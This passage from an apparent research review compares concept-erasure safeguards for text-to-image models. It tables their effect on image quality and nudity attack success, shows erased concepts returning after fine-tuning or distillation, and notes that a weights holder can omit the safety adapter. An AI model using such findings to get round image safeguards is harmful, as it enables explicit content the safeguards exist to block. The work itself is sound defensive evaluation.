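|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 76.3 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 67.6% |
| SAGE | 75.4 | 26.4 | 15.9 | 1.2% |
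| RECE | 74.8 | 26.0 | 17.5 | 18.1% |
| SLD | 73.9 | 25.5 | 21.9 | 59.8% |
| DES | 71.6 | 25.5 | 16.2 | 1.0% |
| STEREO | 69.9 | 24.6 | 21.7 | 2.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 23.9 | 20.7 | 0.4% |
| MACE | 62.6 | 23.8 | 24.9 | 7.4% |

DES has a TIFA score 6.2% lower than the unmodified model's, although the older measures show almost no damage. Its FID is better than the unmodified model's, and its CLIPScore is only one point lower. On TIFA's questions about food, the score fell from 84.1 to 71.1. Yousaf and colleagues call this a 13.0% loss, but it is a loss of 13.0 percentage points, or 15.5% of the original score.

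FID is the more misleading of the two older measures. CLIPScore ranks the methods in the same order as TIFA, apart from a tie between SLD and DES, so some of the illusion comes from treating a one-point drop as negligible. CLIPScore is much less useful than TIFA for finding out what went wrong, because for DES it was nearly the same for every type of question, including food.

Yousaf and colleagues attribute the loss to a reduced spread of embeddings. DES shrank the spread for harmless prompts to 80% of the original, and to 68% for food prompts. It also changed which prompts were close to each other. If "three golden retrievers" and "two golden retrievers" end up with nearly the same embedding, the denoiser has little information about how many dogs to draw. Across question types, the loss on TIFA correlated strongly with both the reduced spread (r = −0.86) and the changed neighbours (r =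 −0.90).

These correlations rest on only 11 types of question, but repairing DES with SAGE's terms provides better evidence. Adding only the spread term raised TIFA from 71.6 to 74.5, and adding only the term that preserves similarities between neighbours raised it to 76.0. Adding both raised it to 75.4, close to the unmodified model's 76.3, and the food score recovered to 83.5. Keeping the relationships between prompts may therefore matter more than keeping the overall spread. However, using both terms gave a slightly lower attack success rate than using the neighbour term alone (1.2% against 1.7%).

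Longer prompts make the damage easier to see. On 100 harmless prompts averaging 66 words, GPT-4o gave the unmodified model a score of 56.1, SAGE 53.0 and DES 44.5, which is about a fifth lower than the unmodified model.

The evidence that SAGE preserves detail is weaker when it covers several harms. Yousaf and colleagues report only CLIPScore for that version, and it fell to 24.9. In the table, methods with similar CLIPScores have TIFA scores of about 70. A full test should also include safety-adjacent prompts, since ordinary prompts about apples and dogs don't test whether the model still draws surgery or boxing. Park and colleagues' 150 safety-adjacent terms would be a good starting point.

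### Whether concepts return after fine-tuning

People often fine-tune image generators to teach them a new style or subject, and this can undo the safety training even when the new pictures are harmless. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, trained protected versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on three sets of cartoon-style pictures, which they had checked for exposed body parts. They then gave the models prompts that tend to produce nudity.

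The table shows the share of images in which NudeNet found exposed body parts, averaged over the three sets after fine-tuning. SDD is another erasure method. The last column shows results when the researchers kept the safety adapter separate during fine-tuning.

| Protection | Before | After | After, adapter kept separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 50.8% | – |
| ESD, full training | 11.5% | 27.4% | – |
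| ESD, LoRA adapter | 4.5% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| SDD, full training | 4.3% | 24.8% | – |
| SDD, LoRA adapter | 3.7% | 29.1% | 1.8% |

SDD's adapter gave the best protection at first but the worst after ordinary fine-tuning, so a low initial nudity rate doesn't predict how long the protection will last. Nudity also returned before the model had fully learned the cartoon style, so a developer who fine-tunes for only a few hundred steps may still lose much of the protection.

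The fine-tuning seems to have partly reversed the safety training. When the researchers subtracted the fine-tuning's weight changes from the original model, the model generated less nudity, which suggests that part of their effect was to increase nudity.

Their remedy is to detach the safety adapter, fine-tune the original model and then add both sets of changes:

new weights = original weights + safety changes + fine-tuning changes

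This worked well for nudity. For a broader set of harmful prompts, the share that Q16 flagged with ESD's adapter still rose from 41.4% to 48.7%, compared with 66.6% without the separation. The remedy also requires whoever does the fine-tuning to reattach the adapter. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can do this, but someone with a copy of the weights can leave the adapter off.

Developers who used discovery to find unsafe concepts should repeat it after fine-tuning too. Fine-tuning may bring back a concept that nobody named, which a test of the usual seven categories could miss.

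### Results on newer models

Most of the results so far come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which date from 2022. Park and colleagues tested CALM and two older safeguards on newer generators, using Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | No safeguard | SLD | SAFREE | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.7% | 64.6% | 27.8% | 7.6% |
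| Stable Diffusion XL | 69.6% | 70.9% | 30.4% | 24.1% |
| FLUX.1 | 73.4% | 64.6% | 72.2% | 43.0% |
| SANA1.5 | 39.2% | 38.0% | 27.8% | 16.5% |
| OmniGen2 | 62.0% | 55.7% | 32.9% | 19.0% |

CALM was the best of the three on every model, but it cut the rate by 90% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and by only 69% on OmniGen2 and 41% on FLUX.1. SAFREE worked fairly well on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but did almost nothing on FLUX.1. A safeguard's results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 are therefore a poor guide to how much protection it will give on other models.

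Results can differ even between versions of the same model. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the average attack success rate against SAGE was 12.2%, about ten times the rate on version 1.4. SAGE also lowered the model's TIFA score by 3.4 points, compared with 0.9 points on version 1.4.

Faster models raise a further problem. Developers often train a "student" model to generate images in one to four steps instead of the dozens its "teacher" needs. Ziv and Sharif compared two such pairs on 1,000 explicit prompts. The table shows the share of images NudeNet flagged. They made FLUX SCFM themselves from FLUX Dev. EraseAnything is an erasure method designed for newer generators.

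| Erasure method | SD 3.5 Large (teacher) | SD 3.5 Turbo (student) | FLUX Dev (teacher) | FLUX SCFM (student) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 32.3% | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 22.5% | 21.1% | 27.8% |
| EraseAnything | 14.8% | 29.9% | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| ESD | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.7% | 8.4% |
| DICE | – | 3.2% | – | 5.3% |

The students were less safe than their teachers before erasure, and every existing erasure method left more nudity in the student than in the teacher. Speed and safety don't seem to conflict directly, because the weight changes that made a model faster were almost perpendicular to those that erased nudity. The problem may be the "nudity" direction that ESD uses. Training the student builds classifier-free guidance into the prompted prediction and changes the unprompted prediction only indirectly. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, the resulting direction had a cosine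 similarity of only 0.30 with the teacher's.

DICE still uses this direction, but it trains evenly across all noise levels, since the distortion is worst when the picture is mostly noise. It also penalises departures from the student's original predictions. Image quality fell only slightly, but the protection was weaker against deliberate attacks. An attack that optimised each prompt using the model's weights succeeded 26.5% of the time on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo and 50.0% on FLUX SCFM.

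The number of steps matters for ordinary models too. Reducing FLUX Dev from 50 steps to 16 raised the share of flagged outputs from 25.6% to 28.1%, so researchers should test with the settings people will use. Safeguards that act at particular steps may need redesigning for student models. For example, a four-step model gives Concept Corrector far fewer chances to detect and correct a problem.
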